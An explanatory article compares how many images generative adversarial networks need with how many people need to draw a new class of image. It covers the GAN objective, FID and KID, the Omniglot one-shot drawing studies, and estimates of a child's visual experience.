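# Why generative adversarial networks need far more images than people, and what reduces the need

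## How a GAN learns a class of images, and what a comparison with people has to count

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning system that makes new images resembling those in a given collection. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). GANs usually need thousands to hundreds of thousands of images of a class before their output looks right, whereas a person who sees an unfamiliar written character once can usually draw another version of it. This difference is hard to quantify because the person has years of visual experience, while a standard GAN starts from random settings. The usual measures of a GAN's output also don't capture whether anybody would recognise the picture.

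### Two networks and one objective

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called its weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the output improves by some measure. A GAN contains two such networks.

The generator takes in a list of random numbers, the random input vector, and puts out an image. In the early model that Mirza and Osindero (2014) describe in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, 100 random numbers go in and the 784 pixel values of a small handwritten digit come out. Different random numbers give different digits. The discriminator takes in an image and puts out one number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the training collection and not from the generator. A single expression ties the two together:

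$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here x is a real image, z is a random input vector, G(z) is the image the generator makes from z, and D is the discriminator's score. The symbol 𝔼 means "average over". The first term is high when real images score near 1, and the second is high when generated images score near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the total and the generator's weights to lower it.

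Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image x the score p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the probability densities of real and generated images. Substituting this score into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when its images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and the best discriminator then gives every image a score of ½.

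The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and access to the true distribution of images. A real training run has only a finite set of images. If that set replaces the true distribution, the same argument shows that the ideal generator reproduces those images, each equally often, and makes nothing else. New faces appear because networks of limited size, after limited training, fit the set only roughly. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that optimising the discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would make it overfit, meaning that its scores would depend on the particular training images.

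### One training step, in order

1. The training program draws a small batch of random input vectors, and the generator turns each into an image.
2. The program draws an equally large batch of real images from the training collection.
3. The discriminator scores both batches. For every weight in the discriminator, the program works out which direction of change would raise the objective (this set of directions is the gradient) and shifts the weight slightly that way. The generator stays as it is.
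4. The program draws fresh random vectors, the generator makes new images from them, and the discriminator scores these too.
5. The program traces each score backwards. It works out how the score would change with each pixel of the generated image, and then how each pixel would change with each weight of the generator. It shifts the generator's weights accordingly and leaves the discriminator alone.

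Then the cycle starts again. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several rounds of steps 1 to 3 before each generator update, but used one round in their experiments because that took the least computation.

Real images enter the process only in step 2, where they update the discriminator's weights. The generator learns about faces or digits only through step 5, which gives it directions for altering the pixels it has just produced. Goodfellow and colleagues counted this as a possible advantage, because pieces of the training images are not copied directly into the generator's weights. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the discriminator as more like a teacher than an adversary, and adds that the method inherits the usual failures of supervised learning, including overfitting. If the folder is small and the discriminator overfits, the generator has no other source of information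 about the real images.

The objective as written also has a practical flaw. Early in training the generated images are poor, and the discriminator gives them scores near 0. The discriminator commonly ends in a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If it does, and a generated image scores 0.01, the gradient of log(1 − D) at the sigmoid's input has size 0.01, so almost nothing reaches the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed that the generator maximise log D instead, which gives a gradient of size 0.99 at the same point. Most later GANs kept some version of this fix.

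GAN loss functions have changed since. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) presents R3GAN, whose loss scores real and generated images relative to each other and adds a penalty that keeps training stable. R3GAN drops many of the tricks that earlier GANs depended on. By late 2026, adversarial training is also used as a final stage for other kinds of models. *ROAD* (2026) uses a single GAN loss to turn an already trained diffusion model (a generator that removes noise from an image over many steps) into one that needs a single step. Unlike a GAN trained from random weights on a set of images, the finished model had learned most of what it can draw before the adversarial training began.

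### One class or many

A GAN for a single class, such as faces, trains only on images of that class. Mirza and Osindero built the other common kind, the class-conditional GAN, in which both networks receive a label along with their usual input. For the digit 7, the generator gets a random vector and the label "7", and the discriminator gets an image and the same label and estimates whether the image is a real 7. In the objective, D(x) becomes D(x|y) and G(z) becomes G(z|y), where y is the label. After training, a user can choose which class to generate by supplying its label.

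A class-conditional GAN uses one set of weights for all its classes, so whatever the discriminator learns about edges or fur from one class can help with another. ImageNet, the standard dataset for class-conditional models, has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, or roughly 1,280 per class (*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models*, 2026). For a model trained on ImageNet, either 1,280 or 1.28 million is therefore a defensible count of the images it used to learn to make goldfish.

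### What FID and KID measure

Most of the experiments on GANs and small datasets report one of two numbers. The first is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. The recipe starts with Inception, a network that learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories. Each image goes through Inception, and the evaluator keeps the 2,048 numbers that its last pooling layer produces, a kind of summary of what is in the picture. The evaluator does this for the real images and for, typically, 50,000 generated ones, then takes the mean m and the covariance C (how the numbers spread and vary together) of each set:

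$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscript w marks the real set. The first term compares the average pictures and the second compares the spreads. A lower FID is better. Heusel and colleagues checked the measure by adding noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to photographs of celebrities, and FID rose steadily as the damage increased.

FID is inaccurate when computed from few images. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) compared the training and test sets of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Both sets are real images from the same source, so the true distance should be about zero, but FID computed from 10,000 images was about 8.1. This error from sample size alone was more than three times the FID of the best GAN on CIFAR-10 two years later, which was 2.42. Bińkowski and colleagues also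 proved that no unbiased estimator of FID exists, and constructed a case in which FID computed from 50,000 samples reliably ranked two models in the wrong order.

Their replacement is the kernel inception distance, or KID. It uses the same Inception features but compares images in pairs, with the similarity (1 + x·y/d)³, where x and y are the two feature lists and d is their length. KID is the average similarity among real images, plus the average among generated images, minus twice the average across the two sets. It never compares an image with itself, which makes it right on average at any sample size. On the CIFAR-10 test it was essentially zero with 2,000 images.

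A measure that is right on average can still miss real differences, though. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, used KID to compare 780 real images with a second set whose features they had altered in a known way. When they shifted the average, KID detected the change in 20 runs out of 20. When they moved every image's features 10 per cent closer to the average, which reduces variety, KID detected the change in only 4 of 20. A GAN trained on too few images often produces too little variety, and researchers turn to KID when datasets are small. A good KID on a few hundred images is therefore weak evidence of diversity.

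Both numbers compare two whole sets of images using the features of one classifier. Neither measures whether a person would know what a picture shows, and no step checks which class an image belongs to. A child's drawing of a cat, a circle with two triangles and some whiskers, would score very badly on both against a set of cat photographs, though anybody would call it a cat. Conversely, a generator that only reproduced its training images would have a nearly perfect FID.

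Even on realism, which is closer to what FID is meant to capture, FID agrees poorly with people. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, paid more than 1,000 participants to judge single images as real or fake, and collected 207,000 answers on the output of 41 models. No existing measure, including FID and KID, correlated strongly with the human judgements. GANs often had lower FIDs than diffusion models whose images fooled people more often. In images of faces, the regions that most influenced Inception were typically outside the face. Replacing Inception with a newer network, DINOv2, removed much of the mismatch, but participants judged only whether the images were real, not what they showed.

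Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, improved a generator's individual images step by step, judging quality with an automatic stand-in for human preference. FID also improved on two face datasets, but it got worse on three varied collections, including ImageNet. KID showed the same dependence on the dataset. FID is thus easier to trust for one narrow class, such as faces, than for a broad mixture. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) notes that evaluation should ideally rest on human studies, but these are expensive and hard to scale, so automatic measures are used instead.

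### The 2019 claim

*FIGR* (Clouâtre and Demers, 2019) presents a GAN that trains on many classes so that it can learn a new one from four or eight images. In the introduction, Clouâtre and Demers write that GANs need "several orders of magnitude more data points than humans" to make comprehensible images of a given class. They give no measurement or citation to support this. They later define the quantity to minimise as a person's ability to tell a group of generated images from a group of real ones. They call a test of this ability essential for a proper metric but leave it to follow-up work.

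An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "several" means a thousand or more. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) estimate that a modern high-quality, high-resolution GAN needs about 100,000 to 1,000,000 training images. That is five or six orders of magnitude more than the single example a person sees, which is enough to count as "several".

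But that subtraction compares two different tasks. Karras and colleagues wanted sharp, varied, photographic images, which nobody expects from a person copying a letter. "Comprehensible" is a much lower standard, and no one had established how many images a GAN needs to meet it. Karras and colleagues also showed that, with the right training method, a few thousand images could give good results, which alone removes about two of the five or six orders of magnitude. The claim is roughly the right size for a GAN that starts from random weights, but Clouâtre and Demers did not give a number for the person, a number for the GAN, or a common test for both.

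### Two counts

*A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (Abdollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2023), whose 2026 version covers more than 230 papers, uses "limited data" for 50 to 5,000 training images and "few-shot" for 1 to 50. "One-shot" means a single image. The ranges come from the experiments researchers run, so the boundary at 50 does not mark a change in how models learn. These counts exclude images from earlier training, and a "ten-shot" face generator has nearly always trained on a large set of other faces first.

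A comparison with people therefore needs two numbers for each learner:

- **New-class examples** are the images of the class to be learned that the learner receives.
- **Background data** is everything the learner saw before those, whether another dataset or years of looking at the world.

Both counts are of distinct images, not of how many times each image was shown. Bińkowski and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 150,000 generator updates, five discriminator updates for each, and 64 real images at a time. That is 48 million showings of 50,000 images, or nearly a thousand per image. A person copying a new character may see it only once, so counting distinct images, if anything, understates how much more data the GAN uses.

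The table lists both counts for several learners, using figures from Clouâtre and Demers and from Abdollahzadeh and colleagues. FFHQ, which contains 70,000 photographs of faces from Flickr, is the usual dataset for testing GANs with reduced data.

| Learner | New-class examples | Background data |
|---|---|---|
| GAN trained on FFHQ from random weights | 70,000 faces | none |
| The same kind of GAN, then adapted to face sketches | 10 sketches | 70,000 faces |
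| Clouâtre and Demers' GAN, given a new kind of icon | 8 icons | about 1.5 million icons in more than 18,000 other classes |
| Stable Diffusion (a text-to-image diffusion model), given one new subject | 3 to 5 photographs | 400 million captioned images |
| A person, given a new written character | 1 drawing | years of looking, reading and drawing |

The first two rows describe nearly the same model. The adapted version needs 7,000 times fewer new-class examples than the original, but ten more images in total when the two columns are added. The icon generator needs only eight new-class examples, which is close to what a person needs, but it also relies on about 190,000 background icons for each of those eight.

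A class-conditional GAN trains on all its classes together, so the split between new-class examples and background is a matter of convention. The most useful choice is to count the other classes as background. For the goldfish class, that gives 1,280 new-class examples and about 1.28 million background images.

The last row is awkward because its first entry is the smallest possible count and its second is in years. Converting those years into a number of images requires an assumption about how many images a second of looking counts as, and the size of the human advantage depends on that assumption.

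## Drawing a new character from one example: people and generators compared

To measure how much more data a GAN needs than a person, researchers usually have both draw an unfamiliar written character, because most adults can do it and a small black-and-white picture does not require a large network. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) compared people with computer models on this task and released the dataset that most later comparisons use.

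### The Omniglot dataset

Omniglot contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. The alphabets include Hebrew, Korean and Greek, and invented scripts such as the one in the television series *Futurama*. Lake and colleagues took the printed characters from a website about writing systems and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to draw them with a mouse or trackpad. The dataset also records the path of each stroke over time, so a learner can study how a person made each drawing as well as how it looks.

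Thirty of the alphabets, with 964 characters, serve as background data, and the other 20 are for testing. A learner may study all 19,280 background drawings, then receives a single drawing of a character from an alphabet it has not seen. The original contest had five tasks: pick out another drawing of the same character, split the drawing into pen strokes, draw a new example of the character, invent another character in the style of its alphabet, and invent a character from scratch. Drawing a new example is the task closest to what a GAN does.

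### Bayesian Program Learning, step by step

The model that Lake and colleagues entered in the contest, Bayesian Program Learning or BPL, is not a neural network. It represents each character as a short program for moving a pen. To invent a character, BPL makes a series of random choices:

1. It picks the number of strokes, using the frequencies in the background drawings.
2. It builds each stroke from smaller movements, choosing them from a library of 1,250. Each choice depends on the movement before it, so common sequences such as right angles turn up often. It then picks an exact shape and size for each movement.
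3. It decides where each stroke begins. Half of the time this is somewhere along an earlier stroke, and in 34 per cent of cases it is a position unrelated to the earlier ones. Otherwise the stroke begins at the start or end of an earlier one.

The result is a character type, written ψ. To draw an example of it, BPL adds small random changes to the movements, shifts and rescales the whole, and lays simulated ink along the path. Calling the details of the m-th example θ⁽ᵐ⁾ and its image I⁽ᵐ⁾, the probability of a character together with M drawings of it is

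$$P(\psi)\prod_{m=1}^{M} P(I^{(m)}\mid\theta^{(m)})\,P(\theta^{(m)}\mid\psi)$$

The first factor measures how plausible the character is, the middle one how well the ink matches the picture, and the last one how plausible each variation on the character is. All the frequencies used in these factors come from the background alphabets. The library, for instance, comes from grouping about 55,000 recorded pen movements by shape.

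To learn a character from one image, BPL runs this process backwards to find programs that could have produced the image. It thins the ink to a line one pixel wide and sends an imaginary pen on random walks along it until the pen has covered every part. The walks favour smooth turns, and BPL penalises lifting the pen as much as a 45-degree turn and retracing a line as much as a 90-degree turn. The walks produce up to 150 candidate ways of drawing the character. BPL cuts these into movements from its library, scores them with the formula, and adjusts the best ones to fit the image more closely.

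For each new drawing, BPL picks one of its ten best candidates and runs it again with fresh random changes. Picking by raw probability would select the top candidate nearly every time, so Lake and colleagues weighted the candidates by rank instead: 1 for the best, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third, and so on. The best candidate then accounts for about a third of the drawings.

BPL starts with a lot of information about characters that a GAN lacks. Its designers built in the facts that characters consist of strokes, that strokes attach to one another, and that people make small errors when they draw them.

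### The visual Turing test

Lake and colleagues tested whether BPL's drawings could pass for human ones, using 50 randomly chosen test characters. Eighteen online workers each saw single images of 25 of the characters and were told to "draw a new example", which gave nine human drawings per character. BPL made nine drawings of each character from the same images. The researchers rendered both sets in the same ink and matched the sizes of BPL's characters to a human drawing, so that neither ink nor size would reveal which drawings were BPL's.

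Judges then saw the original character and two grids of nine drawings, and had to pick the grid drawn by the computer. Each judge did this 49 times and saw a running score after every ten trials. The judges were right 52 per cent of the time, which is just distinguishable from the 50 per cent expected from guessing (p = 0.048). Only 3 of the 48 did reliably better than guessing. BPL therefore came very close to matching the human drawings but fell slightly short.

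Removing parts of the model made the machine easier to spot. Judges identified it in 65 per cent of trials when it had to draw every character as one continuous curve, and in 80 per cent when its random variations were three times their normal size. They evidently noticed when nine drawings of one character differed too much, and nine identical copies would probably have stood out too. The test is therefore sensitive to variety, but it has no separate score for variety and no score for whether anyone could tell which character a drawing showed.

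Most people know only one or two alphabets, so Lake and colleagues also trained BPL on just five. The judges were again right 52 per cent of the time with one set of five alphabets, and 57 per cent of the time with another.

The drawing test included no neural networks. The only one considered that could generate images produced such poorly formed strokes that the researchers left it out of the quantitative comparison.

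### Three years later

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed other researchers' work with the dataset. Most of it was on recognition, and much of the apparent progress there came from an easier task. The prototypical network, a classifier that turns each image into a list of numbers and assigns it to the class whose example lies nearest, had an error rate of 4.0 per cent when the wrong answers came from other alphabets and rotated copies had enlarged the background set to 4,800 characters. Lake and colleagues retrained it on the original task, where all the choices belong to one alphabet, and its error rate was 13.7 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for people and 3.3 per cent for BPL. With five background alphabets, the network's error rate was about 30 per cent and BPL's about 4 per cent.

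Several groups had by then built neural networks that draw new examples of a character. Some of the results looked good, but others varied too much or too little, or had smudged strokes. The reviewers doubted that any would pass a visual Turing test, and noted that nobody had compared such drawings with human ones quantitatively. Clouâtre and Demers made their claim the same year, so they had no measurement of a neural generator against people on this task to cite.

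### Scoring variety and recognisability separately

*Diversity vs. Recognizability* (Boutin, Singhal and colleagues, 2022) reported the first such measurements comparing GANs with people. FID was unsuitable because there were only 20 drawings per character. The researchers also wanted to distinguish two kinds of failure that a single score would combine. A generator can copy its example, or it can produce drawings so loose that they no longer show the same character.

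Their measure of diversity is the spread of the drawings that a generator makes from one example. A network called SimCLR, which learned without labels to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image, turns each drawing v into a list of numbers f(v). For N drawings of one character, call the average of their lists a. The diversity is the standard deviation around that average:

$$\text{diversity}=\left(\frac{(f(v_1)-a)^2+(f(v_2)-a)^2+\dots+(f(v_N)-a)^2}{N-1}\right)^{1/2}$$

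The formula measures how far the drawings typically lie from their average. Dividing by N − 1 instead of N corrects for the small number of drawings. A generator that produced the same picture every time would score zero.

Recognisability is the accuracy of a prototypical network on the generated drawings. The network receives one example each of 20 characters and assigns every drawing to one of them, so guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time. A generator that copied its example perfectly would score very well, so the two numbers are only meaningful together.

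Boutin and colleagues held back three characters from each alphabet, 150 in all, and trained their generators on the other 1,473. This is an easier test than the original one, because every alphabet appears in training. The generators had still trained on 29,460 drawings before they drew a new character from one example. The GANs were two versions of the data-augmentation GAN, whose generator receives an example image along with its random vector. The study compared them with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which have one network that compresses an image into a short code and another that rebuilds the image from the code. After training, the second network can turn random codes into new images.

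The classifier identified the GANs' drawings easily, but they looked very much alike. The VAEs' drawings varied more and were harder to recognise. Boutin and colleagues attribute this to the training objectives. A GAN's generator can score well against the discriminator by drawing only the most common forms of a character. A VAE's objective penalises it for every training image it cannot rebuild, so its drawings cover the whole range of training images, including shapes in between that nobody would draw.

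People's drawings, taken from Omniglot's test set, were about as recognisable as the GANs' and more varied. The model closest to people was a VAE called the neural statistician, which learns to summarise several drawings of a character at once. Increasing only the number of drawings of each training character it combined at a time, from 2 to 20, raised recognisability from 53 to 96 per cent and lowered diversity from 2.4 to 1.2. The model still received only one drawing of each test character.

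### Drawings of objects, and diffusion models

Omniglot's characters are simple, and 20 drawings of each are too few to study variety within a class. Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models as Artists*, therefore built a second dataset, QuickDraw-FS. Its drawings come from *Quick, Draw!*, a challenge in which people have 20 seconds to draw a named object. A single name can cover different-looking pictures, such as digital clocks and clocks with hands, so they grouped the drawings by appearance into 665 visual concepts, each with one exemplar and 500 variations. They used 550 concepts for training and 115 for testing. They trained 1,212 GANs, VAEs and diffusion models with various settings on this dataset, and another 1,320 on Omniglot.

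As before, the GANs produced uniform samples and the VAEs produced less recognisable ones. The VAEs also did worse on the harder data. The recognisability of one VAE, the neural statistician, fell from 86 per cent on Omniglot to 78 per cent on the new set. Diffusion models were between GANs and VAEs in diversity, more recognisable than either at the same network size, and closest to people on both datasets.

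However, averages over a whole class can hide differences between individual drawings, so Boutin and colleagues also scored each drawing's originality. They defined this as its distance from the example in the same kind of feature space. They sorted each concept's drawings into ten groups of 50, from least to most original, and plotted recognisability against originality.

At an originality of 0.75, people's drawings were recognisable 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for the best diffusion model and 87 per cent for a simpler one. The best model therefore produced unrecognisable drawings about twice as often as people did. Beyond an originality of 0.53, people outperformed every model plotted.

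The best model used guidance, a technique that exaggerates the influence of the example. At each step the model estimates how to remove noise from the picture twice, once with the example and once without it, and combines the two:

$$(1+\gamma)\times\text{estimate with example}-\gamma\times\text{estimate without}$$

A larger γ makes the drawings more recognisable but less original. With γ = 0, originality ranged from 0.40 to 1.15 and recognisability dropped as low as 70 per cent. With γ = 2, recognisability stayed between 97 and 100 per cent, but originality never passed 0.75. No setting matched people at producing drawings that were both very original and easy to recognise.

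In a further experiment, 102 participants marked the parts of a drawing that mattered most for recognising it. They marked fewer and smaller regions than the diffusion model relied on. For a cat's head they marked the ears, while the model relied on the whole outline. Boutin and colleagues suggest that a person who knows which few features matter can let the rest vary freely. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it.

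Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024) narrowed the gap further in *Latent Representation Matters*. Their models run the diffusion process on a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels, and the team tried six ways of shaping that code. The most successful pulled all drawings of a concept towards its exemplar. The researchers measured each model's distance from people on a plot of average originality, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, against recognisability. The smallest distance was 0.04 with this method and 0.15 with a code that learned to sort drawings into the training categories. They concluded that the gap between people and machines in one-shot drawing is "almost closed".

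There are two reasons to discount this result a little. The figure of 0.04 compares averages, and in 2023 the diffusion models already looked close to people on averages and differed only in the most original drawings. The figure also comes from the best of a series of models that differ in how strongly the code was shaped. That model was chosen by the same distance, so a fresh test would probably give a somewhat larger number.

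### Whom the machines were compared with

The human drawings in Omniglot, which were more diverse than the GANs' drawings, understate how varied people's drawings can be. Omniglot's drawers were copying, because they were told to draw as accurately as possible with the printed character directly above the drawing pad. Boutin and colleagues conceded in 2022 that the variety in Omniglot does not reflect what people can do when they try to be creative.

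QuickDraw-FS has the opposite problem, because its drawers were given a word rather than an example and had known for years what a cat or a clock looks like. The test concepts were new only to the models. A person's success at drawing an unusual but recognisable cat is therefore weak evidence of how well people learn a class from one picture. The grouping by appearance also affected the human score, since it determined which drawings counted as the same concept.

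The visual Turing test avoids both faults, because the 18 people who drew for it saw one unfamiliar character and had to produce a new example of it. It is the best evidence of how people do this task, but it did not include a GAN.

People can do more with a few examples than vary a pen stroke. In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (Zhou, Feinman and Lake, 2023), participants saw a few "alien figures" made of odd geometric shapes, then built new members of the same family on screen from a set of parts, so the task didn't depend on drawing skill. Participants often chose a part or an orientation because it completed a set, and some rearranged the parts in highly novel ways. A program-based model similar to BPL accounted for much of the behaviour but missed these habits, and Zhou and colleagues had to add neural networks to capture them. Measuring how widely features spread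 around their average would hardly distinguish completing a set from adding noise.

### Networks as judges

In the three studies of diversity and originality, networks scored the drawings. Boutin and colleagues tested this scoring in 2022 by swapping in different networks. There was a strong correlation (0.86) between two networks' scores for how much the drawings of each character varied, but only a moderate rank correlation (0.62) between two classifiers' scores for recognisability. In 2024, Boutin and colleagues acknowledged that nothing guarantees that the networks' scores match human perception, but argued that the comparison is still fair because the same networks score both people's and generators' drawings.

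More recent work gives a reason for doubt, because an automatic judge can behave differently on machine drawings than on human ones. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) examined AuDrA, a program that predicts people's creativity ratings well for human drawings. On drawings by language models, its scores mostly followed the amount of ink, with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.69 on human drawings. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues, 2025), 255 people and the language model GPT-4o rated the same pictures. The people clearly preferred human work to an image generator's, but GPT-4o's overall scores showed no significant difference between the two. Neither study tested the networks that scored Omniglot and QuickDraw-FS, so the error there could be small, and it could favour either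 people or generators.

These two studies also compare people with current machines, but they test invention rather than learning a new class. Rondini and colleagues asked artists, non-artists and a version of Stable Diffusion to turn abstract shapes into pictures. Artists ranked first and non-artists second. The model ranked last when its instructions contained no human idea, but it matched the non-artists when they included one.

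In PainterBench, 14 language models built drawings from a given fragment, one tool command at a time. People rated the models' drawings as more creative than a set of human drawings (0.56 against 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1) but less recognisable (0.45 against 0.53). Only 4 of the 14 models scored above the human average for recognisability. The two studies disagree about creativity, which is unsurprising given their different tasks, machines and human samples. The language models, whose drawings were more creative but less recognisable than people's, resemble the VAEs of 2022 more than the GANs.

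### What remains of the 2019 claim

All the generators in the one-shot contests had one new-class example. Their background data differed a great deal:

| Learner | Background drawings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BPL, 30 alphabets | 19,280, with pen movements | judges spotted the machine 52% of the time |
| BPL, 5 alphabets | about 3,000, with pen movements | 52% or 57%, depending on the alphabets |
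| GAN given one example | 29,460 | easy to recognise, too uniform |
| Neural statistician (VAE) | 29,460 | nearest to people in 2022 |
| Guided diffusion model | 275,000 | 92% recognisable where people reached 96% |

Clouâtre and Demers's claim about "comprehensible" images of a given class is wrong for a GAN that has trained on related classes, if "comprehensible" means recognisable and only examples of the new class count. Such a GAN needs one example, as a person does. This was already possible when they wrote, because the data-augmentation GAN was designed in 2017, although nobody had measured it. The claim can only hold for a GAN that starts from random weights and learns a single class. None of these studies trained such a GAN, and how many drawings of one Omniglot character it would need is still unknown.

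Recognisability is a weak test, though, because an exact copy of the example would pass it. The GANs' drawings were less varied than people's, but the results can't be used to estimate how many images would close that gap, because each GAN received only one example of the test character.

The estimate by Karras and colleagues was for photographic images. People cannot produce these, however many examples they see, so there is no human figure to compare with the estimate. Boutin and colleagues therefore compared people and generators on drawing in 2023.

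The GAN was first trained on about 29,000 drawings of other characters, while BPL did nearly as well with 3,000 background drawings as with 19,000. The two were tested differently, so these numbers can't be used to rank them. BPL's designers built in the idea of a pen, which a network that learns only from pixels has to work out from examples. A person copying an unfamiliar letter already has that idea and years of practice using a pen.

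## How much people have seen before they can draw

The adults who copied unfamiliar Omniglot characters from one example already had decades of visual experience. Nobody has recorded everything a person sees during childhood, so researchers estimate the amount from waking hours and eye movements.

### Counting a child's images

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 on distorted photographs, and wanted to compare the children's experience with the training sets of neural networks. They counted fixations, the pauses of the eye on one spot. For the youngest group, whose average age was just over five, the calculation runs as follows:

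1. Records of children's sleep give 99.41 million waking seconds.
2. Children of this age fixate for 390 milliseconds on average when they inspect a picture, which is 2.56 fixations a second.
3. Multiplying the two gives 254.5 million fixations.
4. The view often hardly changes from one fixation to the next, so Huber and colleagues divided by 24 for a lower estimate of 10.6 million images and by 3 for an upper estimate of 84.8 million.

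The waking time comes to 14.7 hours a day, which looks too high given that Huber and colleagues cite 11.5 hours for babies. At 12 hours a day, the total would fall by about a fifth. The choice of divisor matters much more, and both divisors are guesses. Huber and colleagues also give a minimum of 4.2 million, which they describe as one new image a minute, but it is actually one fixation in 60, or a new image every 23 seconds.

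*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) cites an estimate that brains learn from what they see every 100 milliseconds, which would give a five-year-old a larger count of nearly a billion images. The table applies each counting rule to the five-year-old and to 194 hours of video from one child, which researchers have used to train neural networks.

| A new image counts as | By age five | In 194 hours of video |
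|---|---|---|
| every 100 milliseconds | 994 million | 7 million |
| every fixation | 254 million | 1.8 million |
| every 3rd fixation | 85 million | 600,000 |
| every 24th fixation | 10.6 million | 75,000 |
| every 60th fixation | 4.2 million | 30,000 |

Even the lowest count for a five-year-old is about 140 times the 29,460 drawings that the one-shot GANs were trained on before their test. So a person who draws a new character from one example has seen far more images in total than a GAN that does the same. But few of the person's images were of characters, and toddlers see a small number of objects over and over.

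### What networks learned from one child's video

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) tested how much a network can learn from what one child sees. They used SAYCam, a set of videos from three children who wore head cameras between the ages of 6 and 31 months, usually for an hour or two a week. One of them, child S, contributed 194 hours, which is about 3.5 million images at five frames a second but only 16 days of seeing at 12 waking hours a day. Orhan and Lake trained a separate network on each child's video, without labels or any built-in notion of objects or categories.

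Some of these networks turned an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. Orhan and Lake tested these lists on nine tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph or marking its outline, and compared the scores with those of a network of the same design trained on ImageNet. The network trained on child S's video reached 70 per cent of the ImageNet network's performance on average, while an untrained network reached 19 per cent.

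A network trained on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 photographs, also reached 70 per cent. By this measure, one photograph was as useful as about 27 frames, or five and a half seconds of video. But the number of frames needed to match a photograph grows as the video gets longer. Pooling the video of all three children, 472 hours in total, raised the score only from 69.7 to 70.2 per cent, whereas using all of ImageNet instead of a tenth raised it from 69.7 to 100.

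Orhan and Lake also trained generators. A VQGAN, a compression network trained against a discriminator, turned each frame into a 32 × 32 grid of codes. A second network, of the kind used for language models, learned to predict each code from the codes before it. In the test, it had to produce the bottom half of a picture from the top half.

The generator trained on child S usually continued an object's colour, texture, orientation and rough outline correctly, even for photographs of isolated objects from a collection it had never seen. It did badly on finer details and could not give a dog plausible legs. The generator trained on ImageNet did much better on such details. The table gives the FID of the completed pictures (lower is better). For the last column, Orhan and Lake trained each generator further on about 2,000 of the object photographs and tested it on others.

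| Background data | Frames from child S | Objects | Objects, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child S, 3.5 million frames | 45.9 | 55.1 | 31.5 |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million photographs | 62.8 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| ImageNet, 10 per cent | 65.7 | 31.3 | 28.4 |
| ImageNet, 1 per cent | 81.7 | 43.5 | 31.2 |
| None | not tested | not tested | 33.1 |

About 13,000 ImageNet photographs made a better generator of objects than 3.5 million frames of one child's life. More surprisingly, a generator trained only on the 2,000 object photographs had an FID of 33.1 (last column), and training on the child's video first improved this only to 31.5. FID is unreliable with so few images, so the improvement may not be real.

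The video helped most with completing frames from child S's own surroundings. Even there, the generator trained on video from another child, Y, scored 60.4, hardly better than the ImageNet generator.

The comparison is flawed because the ImageNet generators compressed each picture to a 16 × 16 grid to reduce computation. Some of the difference in quality may therefore come from the compression rather than the training images.

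### Later work on child-view video

Estimates of how much video a network would need to match people at recognizing objects fell by a factor of at least 400,000 in two years. In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021), Orhan estimated that human-level accuracy on ImageNet would take between a million and a billion years of natural video. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023) put it at 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years of continuous video, assuming that the network and image resolution were scaled up along with the amount of video. Both figures are extrapolations, and the largest experiment behind the second used 5,000 hours. Such a large drop suggests that the estimates reflect the methods of the time more than any fixed difference between people and machines.

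By 2026 researchers had a larger collection, BabyView, with 868 hours of video from 34 children. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026), Aw, Kotar and colleagues trained a network on pairs of frames less than half a second apart. The network received the whole first frame and a tenth of the second, and had to fill in the rest. To find the outline of an object, the researchers moved one small patch of it and checked which other pixels the network predicted would move too.

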